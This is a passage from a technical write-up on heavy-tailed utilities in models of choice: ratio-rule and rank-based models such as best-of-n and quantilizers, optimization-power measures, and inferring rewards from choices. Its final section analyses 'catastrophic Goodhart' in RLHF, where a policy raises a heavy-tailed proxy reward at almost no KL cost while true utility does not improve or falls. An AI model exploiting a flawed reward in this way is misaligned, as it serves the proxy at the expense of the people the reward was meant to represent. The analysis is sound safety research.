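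Where the Boltzmann chooser adds a Gumbel error to each utility, the ratio-rule chooser multiplies each utility by a positive random error ε and picks the option with the highest product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the choice stays the same because the logarithm is increasing. *Joint Location and Cost Planning in Maximum Capture Facility Location* (2022) sets out the two versions side by side and notes that this step needs both the utility and the error to be positive. If log ε is 1/γ times a standard Gumbel variable, the choice probabilities follow the ratio rule for uniform μ, and

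P(ε ≤ z) = exp(−z^(−γ))

This is the Fréchet distribution, whose upper tail is a power law with index γ. The Gumbel error behind the Boltzmann model has an exponential upper tail with rate β. The existence conditions γ < α and β < r therefore both require the errors to have a heavier tail than the utilities. An exponential tail is always lighter than a Pareto tail, so on a long enough menu the best options stand out from any Gumbel noise.

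In a multiplicative model, the standard deviation of perceived utility is proportional to the utility, as *Generalized Multivariate Extreme Value Models for Explicit Route Choice Sets* (2018) observes. For γ ≤ 2 the Fréchet standard deviation is infinite, but the quantiles are still proportional to the utility. At γ = 1.5, half of a chooser's impressions of an option worth 10 lie between 8 and 23. For an option worth 1,000, the range is 800 to 2,300.

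Multiplying U by a Fréchet error and adding a Gumbel error to log U give identical choice probabilities, so researchers can't tell from choices which one a person does. Mattsson, Weibull and Lindberg (2014), in *Extreme values, invariance and choice probabilities*, derive closed-form probabilities for a wide class of errors without specifying either form. Researchers can, however, test whether the odds depend on differences or ratios of some independently measured quantity, such as money or time.

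Fosgerau and Bierlaire (2007), in *Circumventing the problem of the scale*, ran this test on surveys in which people chose between hypothetical journeys. The utilities are negative because they combine fares and travel times, so the multiplicative model gives the cost version of the ratio rule. A 10-minute saving matters equally on short and long journeys under the additive model, but matters less on long journeys under the multiplicative model. The table gives log-likelihoods, where values closer to zero mean a better fit.

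| Survey and model | Additive error | Multiplicative error |
|---|---|---|
| Danish train users, simple logit | −1,971 | −1,799 |
| Danish bus users, simple logit | −4,256 | −3,958 |
| Danish car drivers, simple logit | −5,070 | −4,304 |
| Swiss rail users, fixed tastes | −1,668 | −1,676 |
| Swiss rail users, tastes vary between people | −1,595 | −1,569 |
| Swiss high-speed train survey, simplest model | −5,189 | −4,989 |
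| Swiss high-speed train survey, richest model | −3,466 | −3,497 |

For the Danish drivers, who made 8,589 choices, multiplicative error assigns each observed choice a probability about 9% higher on average than additive error does. In all three Danish samples, the simple multiplicative model fits better than an additive model that lets tastes vary with income and between individuals. The Swiss results are mixed. On the high-speed train survey, multiplicative error fits better in 10 of 16 model variants but worse in the richest one, which suggests that it partly acts as a proxy for differences between people. Fosgerau and Bierlaire say it is not universally better.

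### Experiments on stakes and errors

In *Cognitive Imprecision*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021) tested proportional error by changing the stakes. They offered 20 Columbia University students a choice between a sure amount and a 58% chance of a larger one. The sure amount took six values from $5.55 to $31.40, and the prize was between one and four times as large. Each student faced the same choices several times in random order. If people perceive amounts with a constant error on a logarithmic scale, multiplying both amounts by the same factor should leave the choice frequencies unchanged.

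The choice frequencies came close to this prediction. The curves for the six stakes nearly coincided when plotted against the ratio of prize to sure amount, although the $31.40 curve differed somewhat from the others. On pooled data, a single curve predicted held-out choices about as well as six separate ones (log-likelihoods of −940 and −938). With separate parameters for each student, a single curve per student did far better than six (−678 against −2,215), because the six-curve model overfitted.

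Khaw and colleagues attribute the noise in choices between amounts of money to the rough mental estimates people make when a trade-off is hard to calculate. On this account, people offered a choice between $20 and $22 for certain should always take the $22, but the ratio rule with γ = 1.5 predicts that 46% of them would take the $20. A γ fitted to hard choices therefore shouldn't be used for easy ones.

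Scale invariance also has limits when people name a price. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022) asked people how much they would pay for a lottery. The logarithm of the price was linear in the logarithm of the payoff, but the size and even the sign of the relative risk premium changed with the stakes.

Studies that hold the value difference constant give less support to proportional error. At γ = 1.5, the ratio rule predicts that people choose 2 over 1 in 74% of cases but 11 over 10 in only 54%. The Boltzmann model predicts the same accuracy for both pairs. *High-value decisions are fast and accurate, inconsistent with diminishing value sensitivity* (Shevlin, Smith and colleagues, 2022) compared low-, middle- and high-value pairs in three experiments, with 270 choices per person. 44 people chose between snacks they had rated, 50 chose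 between abstract images, and 70 chose between arrays of coloured squares whose point values they had learned.

People decided faster on high-value pairs than on middle-value pairs in all three experiments. They were also significantly more accurate in the first two, after adjusting for the value difference. Proportional error predicts the opposite. Pirrone and Tsetsos objected that high values might increase people's motivation instead of their ability to tell options apart. In *Reply to Pirrone and Tsetsos* (2022), the team agreed that valuing options and deciding between them are distinct processes, but maintained its conclusion.

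A larger reanalysis found that the options' total value had no consistent effect on accuracy. *High-value decisions are made quickly, with no consistent effect on accuracy* (Pirrone, Sala and Evans, 2025) combined 40 datasets of two-option choices. When total value rose by one standard deviation, the log-odds of a correct choice changed by −0.038 (standard error 0.026). The effect was clearly negative only when people judged which of two stimuli was brighter (−0.255). It was close to zero for preferences (0.029) and for numbers and gambles (−0.019). Estimates for individual datasets ranged from −0.50 to 0.21.

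This is evidence against strictly proportional error on the scales the experimenters used. But for snacks and images, those scales were people's own ratings, and a rating might already be something like the logarithm of how much a person would give up for the item. This objection is weaker for points and money. The experiments also cover narrow ranges. The sure amounts in the 2021 gambles differ by a factor of less than 6 and the learned colour values by a factor of 12, whereas the best option on the million-option Pareto menu is worth about 850 times the median.

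Using log(1 + U/s) as the utility is a compromise that fits both patterns. It gives each option a weight of (1 + U/s)^γ. For utilities well below s, the model behaves like a Boltzmann model with β = γ/s, and errors have a constant size. For utilities well above s, it behaves like the ratio rule, and errors are proportional to utility. The model allows utilities of zero, and for a Pareto tail it exists whenever γ is below α. But the analyst has to estimate s, and can't tell where proportional error begins from data confined to utilities below s.

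### What a transformation implies about gambles

Transforming utility can change the preferences that the model attributes to a chooser. In expected utility theory, the value of a gamble is the average utility of its outcomes, so someone whose utility is log U is much more averse to risk than someone whose utility is U. The defence of the logarithm is that it may describe only the chooser's errors. The chooser would then still value a gamble at its average U, but perceive that average with proportional error.

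Suppose one option gives a utility of 100 for certain and another gives 1 or 1,000 with equal probability. The gamble's average utility is 500.5, but its average log utility equals that of a certain 31.6. With γ = 1.5 and equal base weights, the model favors the gamble if it averages utility and the certain option if it averages log utility.

| What the logarithm describes | Gamble is equivalent to | Gamble chosen |
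|---|---|---|
| the person's preferences | a sure 31.6 | 15% |
| only the person's errors | a sure 500.5 | 92% |

As γ rises toward perfect rationality, the first chooser always takes the sure option and the second always takes the gamble. If every option has a certain outcome, the two readings give identical predictions, so we can't tell from such data which is right. An assistant that acts on the inferred utilities would then have no basis for deciding whether to gamble on the person's behalf. A cap can also be read in two ways. If a cap of 100 applies to each outcome, the gamble is worth 50.5 and the sure option is better. If it applies to each option's average, the two options tie.

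Errors can also enter before the averaging, which complicates the errors-only defence. In the model that Khaw and colleagues tested, people misperceive each payoff and correct for this by shrinking their estimates toward typical amounts. The shrinkage reduces large payoffs proportionally more than small ones, so people appear risk-averse even though their utility for small sums is linear. In an older experiment that they reanalyse, someone was indifferent between keeping five cents and taking a 50% chance of about 10.7 cents, when 10 cents would have been a fair prize. *Choice among Lotteries when Preferences are Stochastic* (Dagsvik, 1998) extends the axioms of expected utility to preferences that vary randomly. Combined with Luce's choice axiom, the extended axioms imply a family of models for choices between lotteries, and a further invariance assumption fixes the family's mathematical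 form.

The errors-only reading fails when the heavy tail lies within a single option. For example, a lottery might give a utility of 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Its average utility is infinite, and so is the logarithm of that average. Averaging the logarithms of the outcomes instead makes the lottery equivalent to a certain utility of 4, but this treats the chooser as risk-averse. If the utilities grow fast enough, as they can in de Blanc's theorem, the average logarithm is infinite too.

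## Measuring rationality by quantile or rank

Capping utility or taking its logarithm makes its tail lighter, but the predictions then depend on the analyst's choice of cap, scale or zero point. Ranking the options avoids these choices. The quantile Q(x) of an option is the share of the base distribution μ with utility no higher than U(x), so an option at quantile 0.97 is at least as good as 97% of what the chooser would pick at random. Any strictly increasing transformation of utility leaves Q unchanged.

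If utility has a continuous distribution under μ, so that two independent draws tie with probability zero, then Q is uniform between 0 and 1, however heavy the tail. For any t between 0 and 1, let u be a utility level such that a share t of the options under μ has utility at most u. An option drawn from μ has Q ≤ t exactly when its utility is at most u, which happens with probability t.

A rank-based model multiplies μ(x) by a weight w(Q(x)). Its normalizer is the integral of w(t) from 0 to 1, so an analyst can compute it without knowing anything about the utilities. Matrenok and colleagues use the same fact to train language models.

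### Four models

The simplest choice is to replace U with Q in the Boltzmann model. This exponential-quantile model has weights exp(βQ), and integrating exp(βt) from 0 to 1 gives Z = (e^β − 1)/β, which is finite for every β.

The best of n draws from μ has a quantile of at most t only if all n draws do, which happens with probability t^n. Differentiating gives the best-of-n density, nt^(n−1). The formula also works when n is not a whole number. Best-of-n weights options by Q^(n−1), which equals exp((n − 1) log Q), so it is a Boltzmann model with utility log Q and inverse temperature n − 1.

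A quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution, which gives a constant density of 1/q above quantile 1 − q and zero below it.

The tail-power model uses −log(1 − Q) as the utility, so its weights are (1 − Q)^(−β). Their integral is 1/(1 − β) if β is below 1 and infinite otherwise.

| Model | Parameter | Normalizer | Density at quantile t | Mean quantile | Largest ratio of p to μ |
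|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential-quantile | β > 0 | (e^β − 1)/β | βe^(βt)/(e^β − 1) | 1/(1 − e^(−β)) − 1/β | β/(1 − e^(−β)) |
| Best-of-n | n ≥ 1 | 1/n | nt^(n−1) | n/(n + 1) | n |
| Quantilizer | q from 0 to 1 | q | 1/q for t above 1 − q | 1 − q/2 | 1/q |
| Tail-power | β from 0 to 1 | 1/(1 − β) | (1 − β)(1 − t)^(−β) | 1/(2 − β) | infinite for β > 0 |

Using ranks does not by itself guarantee valid probabilities. The tail-power model gives them only when β < 1, because −log(1 − Q) has an exponential distribution with rate 1 under μ, which is the borderline case for the ordinary Boltzmann model. For Pareto utilities, 1 − Q equals U^(−α), so the weights are U^(αβ). This is the ratio rule with γ = αβ, and β < 1 is equivalent to the earlier condition γ < α. For exponential utilities with rate r, the tail-power weights give the ordinary Boltzmann model with inverse temperature βr.

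Using ranks also fixes the maximum-entropy argument, which fails for heavy-tailed utilities. For any target mean quantile between 0.5 and 1, the exponential-quantile model is the distribution closest to μ that has that mean quantile.

### Optimization power and related measures

Rating a chooser by rank predates its use in reward learning. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) uses a preference ordering and a measure over outcomes to compute the share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Optimization power is the base-2 logarithm of one over that share, so achieving an outcome in the top thousandth corresponds to about 10 bits.

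Without ties, optimization power is −log₂(1 − Q) bits. A random chooser averages 1.4 bits, and a chooser that takes the best of 12 random options averages 4.5. The tail-power model is therefore a Boltzmann model with optimization power as the utility. Each extra bit halves the share of options and multiplies the weight of each by 2^β. At β = 1 these effects cancel, so every bit contributes equally to the normalizer, which is infinite because there is no limit on the number of bits.

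The forum post *A universal score for optimizers* (2018) proposes nearly the same quantity for actions, called the C-score. The post interprets the score by comparing the agent with a bot that acts at random. The share of actions at least as good as the agent's is the probability that the bot does at least as well. Moving from the top 10% to the top 1% adds as much to the score as moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1%.

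A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the share of outcomes at least as good is a tail area, like a p-value, and is not the right measure of evidence. If every optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though a random process would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The rank-based models avoid this problem because they assign a density to the quantile the chooser achieved. At quantile 0.97, best-of-12 has a density of 8.6, so the choice is evidence for best-of-12 over random choice by 8.6 to 1, not the 33 to 1 that one might infer from the tail area. The same choice is overwhelming evidence against best-of-1,000, which would almost never produce a result that low.

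Another commenter complained that optimization power ignores the number of trials. A chooser can indeed reach any n by trying enough options. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, instead measure efficiency, as the base-10 logarithm of the resources a random walk uses divided by the resources the organism uses. If every draw uses the same resources and independent draws replace the random walk, best-of-12 scores close to zero on this measure. It reaches an average quantile of 0.923 with 12 draws, and random search needs an average of 13 draws to match an option at that quantile. A fitted n therefore measures how good a person's choices are, but not how efficiently the person found them.

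Jessica Taylor's quantilizers use ranking as a decision rule for AI systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* explains that the base distribution might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so if actions can have hidden, nonnegative costs, its expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The same reasoning limits the expected cost of best-of-n to n times that of the base distribution, but gives no bound for the tail-power model.

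Taylor also showed that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with this cost guarantee. If no option's probability can rise by more than a given factor, a chooser gains most by raising the probabilities of the best options by that factor. When the factor is 12, the quantilizer has a mean quantile of 0.958, compared with 0.923 for best-of-12 and 0.917 for the exponential-quantile model. Under the Pareto distribution with α = 2, the corresponding mean utilities are 6.9, 6.2 and 6.1. If utility has a finite mean under μ, limiting the probability ratio keeps expected utility finite, but limiting KL divergence does not guarantee this.

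Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, rank whole policies. Their theory concerns agents that are part of the physical world they reason about. They define an agent's intelligence as

g = −log P(a policy drawn from the baseline does at least as well as the agent's own)

where doing well means having a low expected loss, given a prior and a loss function. They suggest a baseline that gives simpler policies more probability. No agent can have infinite g under their definition, but they expect that agents with arbitrarily high finite g exist.

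### Fitting the models to choices

Suppose a person makes five choices, at quantiles 0.99, 0.95, 0.80, 0.97 and 0.90. For best-of-n, the log-likelihood relative to random choice is 5 log n + (n − 1) Σ log Q_i. Setting its derivative to zero gives

n̂ = −5 / Σ log Q_i = 5/0.420 = 11.9

The maximum-likelihood β for the exponential-quantile model makes the model's mean quantile equal the observed mean, 0.922. When β is large, the model's mean quantile is close to 1 − 1/β, so the estimate is about 1/0.078, or 12.8. The quantilizer's likelihood is q^(−5) as long as every choice lies in the top fraction q, so the best q is the smallest one that includes the worst choice, 0.20. For the tail-power model, the estimate of 1 − β is one over the average of −log(1 − Q). That average is 3.00, so β is 0.67.

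| Model | Estimate | Log-likelihood relative to random choice | Predicted share of choices below quantile 0.80 | Predicted share above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential-quantile | β = 12.8 | 7.76 | 7.7% | 12% |
| Best-of-n | n = 11.9 | 7.80 | 7.0% | 11% |
| Quantilizer | q = 0.20 | 8.05 | 0% | 5% |
| Tail-power | β = 0.67 | 4.52 | 41% | 22% |

Five choices are too few to distinguish the top three models in the table, but they favor best-of-n over the tail-power model by about 27 to 1. The tail-power model predicts many mediocre choices along with many excellent ones, and this person made no mediocre ones. The estimates are also rough, with a 95% confidence interval for n running from 3.9 to 24.

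The quantilizer is a fragile model of a person because the estimate of q depends only on the person's worst choice. A single slip to quantile 0.30 would raise the estimate from 0.20 to 0.70. If the analyst had already fixed q at 0.20, the slip would have probability zero. Mixing in a small probability of random choice solves this problem but adds another parameter.

For the person described earlier, who always picks the 99th-percentile option, the estimate of n is 99.5 on every long menu, regardless of the tail. In contrast, the fitted β of the ordinary Boltzmann model fell sharply as the menu grew. Best-of-n also makes the person's actual choice 37 times as probable as random choice does, a much larger improvement than the Boltzmann model gave on the long Pareto menus.

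### Inferring the reward

When utilities are unknown, each candidate utility function assigns every option x a quantile Q(x), and the likelihood of choosing x under best-of-n is μ(x) n Q(x)^(n−1). The normalizer is the same for every continuous candidate, so an extreme option that the person never picked can't dominate the comparison between candidates.

If the chosen option has quantile 0.97 under one candidate and 0.60 under another, the odds at n = 12 are

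(0.97/0.60)^11 ≈ 197

or about 200 to 1 in favor of the first candidate. The strength of the evidence depends on the model, though. The exponential-quantile model with β = 12.8 gives 114 to 1, and the tail-power model with β = 0.67 gives only about 6 to 1. The quantilizer with q = 0.20 rules out the second candidate completely.

#### Contrived utilities

A utility function that happens to put all the observed choices at the very top always fits better than one that puts them near the top. For the five choices above, at n = 12, such a contrived function beats the true utility by about 100 to 1. If the analyst also fits n for the contrived function, the estimate grows without limit, and in the limit the model predicts every choice with certainty.

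The analyst therefore needs a prior that assigns lower probability to contrived utilities. Yudkowsky treats the problem as one of compression. Describing what a mind wants and how powerful it is should take fewer bits than it saves in describing the mind's behaviour. The corresponding prior halves a candidate's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it.

On a menu of a million equally likely options, naming one option takes about 20 bits. A contrived utility function that names the chosen option saves at most the same 20 bits when it predicts that choice, so it doesn't shorten the total description. Under the true utility function, best-of-12 saves an average of 2.3 bits per choice. A utility function that takes 100 bits to describe therefore shortens the total after about 45 choices, ignoring the bits needed to state n. If someone repeatedly picks the same option, a utility function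 that names it does shorten the total, but so does the simpler hypothesis that the person always picks that option. As Yudkowsky notes, if a coin always comes up heads, there is no need to say that it wants to.

#### Estimating a quantile

To estimate Q, an analyst draws options from μ and counts how many have utility no higher than the chosen option. In the reward comparison above, 100 separate draws for each candidate give the log odds a standard error of about 0.9, so the estimated odds could easily be 80 or 500 to 1. With 1,000 draws for each candidate, the standard error is 0.3.

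Very high quantiles take far more draws to estimate. For a relative standard error of 10% on the share 1 − Q, the analyst needs about 100/(1 − Q) draws, which is 10,000 at the 99th percentile and 100 million for a one-in-a-million option. If none of 1,000 draws beats the chosen option, the analyst can say with 95% confidence only that 1 − Q is below 0.003, which corresponds to at least 8.4 bits of optimization power.

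This matters little for best-of-12, whose weights barely change between quantile 0.997 and 1. But in the tail-power model, the estimated weight is infinite if no draw beats the choice. *A universal score for optimizers* suggests sampling mostly from good policies and correcting for the bias, but this requires an optimizer better than the one being measured.

### What ranks leave out

Ranks discard the size of utility differences. Alex Mennen, commenting on the C-score, described two agents with three actions each. One faces utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1 and picks the action worth 0.9. The other faces 0, 0.1 and 1 and picks the action worth 0.1. Both pick their second-best action, so both score 0.58 bits, but the first agent seems much more successful.

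The post's author replied that the two agents might be equally good optimizers, because without randomness a utility function only represents an ordering. Mennen answered that a small misjudgement could explain the first agent's choice, but only a large one could explain the second's. This objection is serious if the noise in choices comes from misjudged utilities. Fitting the ordinary Boltzmann model gives β = 2.2 for the first agent and β = −2.2 for the second, so it describes the second agent as seeking bad outcomes.

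A measure can use the magnitudes of utilities without depending on their units. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) fit β to the behaviour and score it by how much better the fitted model predicts it than random choice does. Doubling the utilities halves the fitted β and leaves the score unchanged. In their example, a mouse that moves toward cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats, out of a maximum of 0.69.

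Their measure gives Mennen's two agents the same score, 0.23 nats, because it counts minimizing a utility as just as goal-directed as maximizing it. They mention that adding a sign would distinguish the two. Because the measure relies on the Boltzmann model, it also handles heavy tails poorly. The person who always picks the 99th-percentile option would score 0.36 nats on the menu of 10,000 Pareto options but 0.05 on the menu of a million, even though larger menus allow higher scores.

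*Optimisation Measures* (2023) gives an example in which the agent with the higher expected utility has the lower optimization power, a rank-based measure. Three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. An agent that always gets the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and an optimization power of 0.58 bits. An agent that gets the best outcome half the time and the worst otherwise has an expected utility of 2 and an average optimization power of 0.79 bits.

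The same post proves that a measure of this kind must be a rescaled expected utility if it varies continuously, does not depend on the units or zero of utility, is zero when expected utility is unchanged, rises whenever expected utility rises, and averages over outcomes. This result leaves little room for a better measure.

Scott Garrabrant's proposal, also described in the post, drops the averaging condition. It measures the smallest KL divergence, averaged under the base distribution, needed to reach an expected utility at least as high as the agent's. This works for the post's finite outcome sets but fails for any utility without an upper bound, even a Gaussian one. Moving a tiny share ε of the probability to an option with high enough utility reaches any target, with a divergence of at most −log(1 − ε).

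The main drawback of a rank-based model for reward learning is that choices can reveal only the order of the options. The model gives odds of exactly 1 to 1 between the earlier Pareto and exponential candidates because they rank the options identically. This removes the Boltzmann model's spurious evidence for the exponential candidate, but an assistant that has learned only the order can't tell whether a 50% chance of the best option is worth more than a guaranteed average one. It needs other evidence about magnitudes, such as choices between gambles.

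Models with a low limit on the probability ratio also assign almost equal probabilities to the best options. For a choice between options at quantiles 0.9999 and 0.99, which are worth 100 and 10 under Pareto utilities with α = 2, the odds from best-of-12 give the better option only a 53% chance of being chosen. The tail-power model with β = 0.67 gives it a 96% chance. A model can keep separating options by a fixed factor ever further up the ranking only if its weights grow without limit, and then it loses the bound on costs.

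### Choosing the base distribution

A quantile is defined only relative to a base distribution. Suppose ten options are worth 1 to 10 and someone picks the one worth 8. Three of the ten options are at least as good, so the choice shows 1.7 bits of optimization power. If the analyst lists the worst option as 91 slightly different versions, the same choice shows 5.1 bits. If the analyst instead splits the best option into eight versions, the figure falls to 0.8 bits.

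Mennen raised this objection to the C-score, which counts actions equally. Dividing an option's base probability among its versions leaves every quantile unchanged, but it requires knowing which options are versions of each other. The ordinary Boltzmann model has the same requirement, as the earlier example of ten paraphrases showed.

Another problem with rank-based models is that adding options can change the odds between two existing ones. With best-of-12, an option at quantile 0.97 is 2.3 times as likely as one at 0.90, if they have equal base probabilities. Adding enough options worse than both to double the total moves the quantiles to 0.985 and 0.95, and the ratio drops to 1.5. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the ordinary Boltzmann model satisfies.

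In the tail-power model, adding options worse than both of the two being compared does not change their relative odds, because it shrinks 1 − Q by the same factor for each. The same is true in best-of-n of adding options better than both, which shrinks Q by the same factor for each. An analyst who is unsure how many bad options to include therefore has a reason to consider the tail-power model, even though it fitted the five choices poorly.

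It is also unclear what choice without regard to utility would look like. In an essay quoted in the discussion of *Optimisation Measures*, a friend drives a visitor to the airport, and the visitor measures the friend's skill by comparing the actual route with random turns at each junction. But the visitor doesn't believe the friend would ever drive that way, so to use this baseline, the visitor has to forget that the driver has a goal while keeping all other beliefs. In language-model training, the reference model provides a definite baseline, but for people the analyst has to choose one, so fitted values of n are comparable only between studies that chose it in the same way.

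#### Repeated choices

Treating a series of choices as one large choice inflates the score. In the C-score post, an agent picks a number from 1 to 10 and receives that number as its utility. Picking 8 once scores 1.7 bits. Picking 8 twice scores 2.7 bits, because only 15 of the 100 possible pairs add up to at least 16. Picking 8 ten times scores 8.5 bits, although the agent has only repeated its first decision.

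When the rounds don't affect each other, the analyst can compute a separate quantile for each one. More rounds then make the estimate of n more precise without making it larger. When early choices affect later ones, only whole policies have well-defined utilities, so the analyst has to rank policies.

One commenter suggested using a distribution over computer programs as the baseline. A short program that always picks 9 has a fixed positive probability and beats the agent in a game of any length. If that probability is one in a million, the agent's score cannot exceed 20 bits. The simplicity baseline of Kosoy and Appel has the same effect. But the score depends on the programming language, and nobody can compute the total probability of all programs that do at least as well as the agent.

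Yudkowsky describes a similar ambiguity for the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers did their optimization once, when they wrote the program, but the program has to search for good moves in every game. A hundred wins therefore count as one achievement if the analyst is measuring the programmers, and as a hundred if the analyst is measuring the program.

Repetition weakens quantilizers too, as MIRI notes. If a 0.1-quantilizer makes ten independent choices, a particular sequence of actions can become 10^10 times as likely as under the base distribution. The guarantee for the whole sequence then gives almost no protection against harm that comes from a combination of individually harmless actions.

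### Ties

Quantiles are uniform only if ties are negligible. If half of all answers pass a test and half fail, Q is 1 for every pass and 0.5 for every fail. At β = 12.8, the formula for the exponential-quantile model gives a normalizer of about 28,000, but the correct value is about 181,000. Matrenok and colleagues therefore calculate the normalizer separately when a reward has only a few possible values.

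In the extreme case where all options have the same utility, every option has Q = 1, so even a random chooser looks perfect. Optimization power avoids this error by counting the options that are at least as good as the chosen one, which gives the chooser zero bits.

A simple correction for ties works for all four models. Let a be the share of options strictly worse than a tied group, and let b be that share plus the group's own. The analyst gives each option in the group the average of w(t) from a to b. These averages add up to the original integral, so the normalizer does not change. For best-of-n, the group's total probability is b^n − a^n, the same as if the chooser broke ties at random. When all options tie, the model predicts random choice whatever its parameter, so the data correctly give no information about rationality.

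### Options with uncertain outcomes

So far each option has had a known utility. If an option is a gamble, the analyst needs a single number for it before ranking it against the others. Yudkowsky proposes ranking plans by expected utility, relative to a measure over all possible plans. The sizes of the possible utilities then affect each gamble's expected utility, but the comparison between gambles uses only their order.

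Ranking options by expected utility can be impossible when the utility within an option is heavy-tailed. The earlier lottery, with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on, each half as likely as the one before, has an infinite mean. A lottery with every prize doubled also has an infinite mean, so expected utility cannot rank one above the other.

*Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) studies choosers who compare options by a quantile of their outcomes, such as the median. The quantile at level p is the smallest utility u for which the outcome is at most u with probability at least p. It exists for every distribution, however heavy the tail. For the original lottery, the median is 2 and the 90th percentile is 16. Doubling the prizes doubles both, so the better lottery now ranks higher.

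The quantile level describes the chooser's attitude to downside risk. At level 0 the chooser picks the option with the best worst case, and at level 1 the option with the best best case. Rostek derives the rule from axioms about preferences. For levels strictly between 0 and 1, these axioms also determine the chooser's beliefs uniquely. She also cites a result by Chambers that quantiles are essentially the only way to evaluate gambles that uses just the order of outcomes and never ranks one gamble above another that is better at every level.

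Maximizing a quantile ignores everything away from the chosen level. Someone who maximizes the median prefers a gamble with a 51% chance of winning 11 and a 49% chance of losing a million to a certain 10. Rostek therefore advises against the rule where the spread of outcomes is a concern, and notes that it does not capture a preference for diversification. For reward inference, the analyst must also estimate the level from choices between gambles, since choices between certain outcomes do not depend on it.

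A chooser can also end up maximizing a quantile by accident. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* examines a search algorithm that repeatedly samples solutions, scores them and concentrates on the highest-scoring ones. When the scores are noisy, keeping a fixed top percentage optimizes a quantile instead of expected utility. A variant called Proportional CE does optimize expected utility.

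Quantilizers and best-of-n can both favor options with lower expected utility if they rank each option by one random outcome. Suppose half the options give a certain utility of 1, and the other half are gambles that give 10 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise. The gambles have an expected utility of 0.5, but they produce all of the top 2.5% of outcomes, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would pick only gambles. Averaging many outcomes per option before ranking corrects this, provided that each option's outcomes have a finite mean.

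## What a KL penalty permits when the learned reward has heavy-tailed errors

So far the utilities have been the chooser's own. In RLHF, the proxy reward only approximates what people want. For each response it is

U = V + X

where V is its true utility and X is the reward model's error. Developers hope that the KL penalty will keep the policy among responses that the reward model scores accurately. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the penalty as the most popular form of regularization as of 2026.

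Kwa and colleagues show that the KL penalty may not protect the true utility V if the reward error X is heavy-tailed. They call this failure "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people optimize for it.

### High reward without any improvement

If utility is heavy-tailed, a chooser can raise its mean with almost no KL divergence by moving a little probability above a very high threshold. Theorem 3 of Kwa and colleagues extends this to policies that write text one token at a time. A policy generally controls its actions but not their outcomes, so it may be unable to produce a given distribution over outcomes. In text generation, however, each token is appended to the text so far, and the reward depends only on the finished text. A policy can therefore produce any distribution over finished texts by giving each token its conditional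 probability under that distribution. The KL divergence over whole texts is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so if the total is tiny, each expected divergence is too.

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under μ and has a finite mean, then for any target there are therefore policies whose proxy reward exceeds it and whose KL divergence is as close to zero as one likes. If the true utility V is light-tailed, the average V of such policies approaches a value no higher than the reference model's as the KL divergence goes to zero. This corollary does not assume that V and X are independent.

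In the earlier Pareto example with a threshold of a million, the policy gained 20 units of reward at a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats. If V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, no policy with that divergence can raise the average of V by more than 0.017.

The average true utility V can fall much further than it can rise. For example, if each text with a proxy reward u above a million has a true utility of −u, the same policy lowers the average by 20 units.

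### What light-tailed errors allow

Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues is more reassuring. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper bound, the average V under the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty weight τ goes to zero.

The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response by exp(βV)·exp(βX), with β = 1/τ, and then normalizes. When V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so the policy achieves the same average V as training on V itself with the same τ. For a standard normal V, that average is 1/τ.

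Kwa and colleagues define "heavy-tailed" but not "light-tailed". Their proof assumes that the optimal policy, which is the Boltzmann solution, exists for every τ. The theorem therefore needs Z(β) to be finite for every β, which rules out exponential tails.

If the error X is exponential with rate r, there is no optimal policy once τ falls to 1/r. V improves only a little as τ approaches that point. For r = 1 and a standard normal V, the average V stays below 1 while the average error grows without limit. At β = 0.9, V averages 0.9 and the error averages 10. The policy's KL divergence is 7.1 nats, of which 6.7 come from selecting for error. A policy with the same KL divergence that selected only for V would raise its average by 3.8.

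### Keeping only the highest-scoring responses

A developer can avoid the normalizer by keeping only responses with a proxy reward above a threshold t, as a quantilizer does. Theorems 5 and 6 of Kwa and colleagues describe what happens to V as t increases when V and X are independent.

Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed errors. It requires X to be subexponential, a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, under which a large sum of two independent errors almost always comes from one large error. It also requires the tail of V to be lighter than that of X by more than a factor of t. The average V among the kept responses then returns to its base value. Theorem 6 covers errors whose tail falls faster than any exponential. For these errors, the average V grows without limit, provided V has no upper bound.

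If V is standard normal, one formula covers both theorems and the exponential case between them. Integration by parts gives

E[V | U ≥ t] = f(t)/S(t)

where f is the density of U under μ and S(t) is the share of responses with U above t. Statisticians call this ratio the hazard rate. For a Pareto error it eventually falls like α/t, for an exponential error it settles at r, and for a normal error it keeps growing. The table gives the average V among the kept responses.

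| Error X | Top 20% | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.99 | 1.24 | 1.88 | 2.80 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

With Pareto errors, V is highest when the developer keeps about the top fifth of responses. If the developer keeps only the top 0.01%, their average error is about 200 and V barely improves. Because this selection uses only the ranks of the responses, it fixes the problem with the normalizer, but it doesn't correct a misspecified reward.

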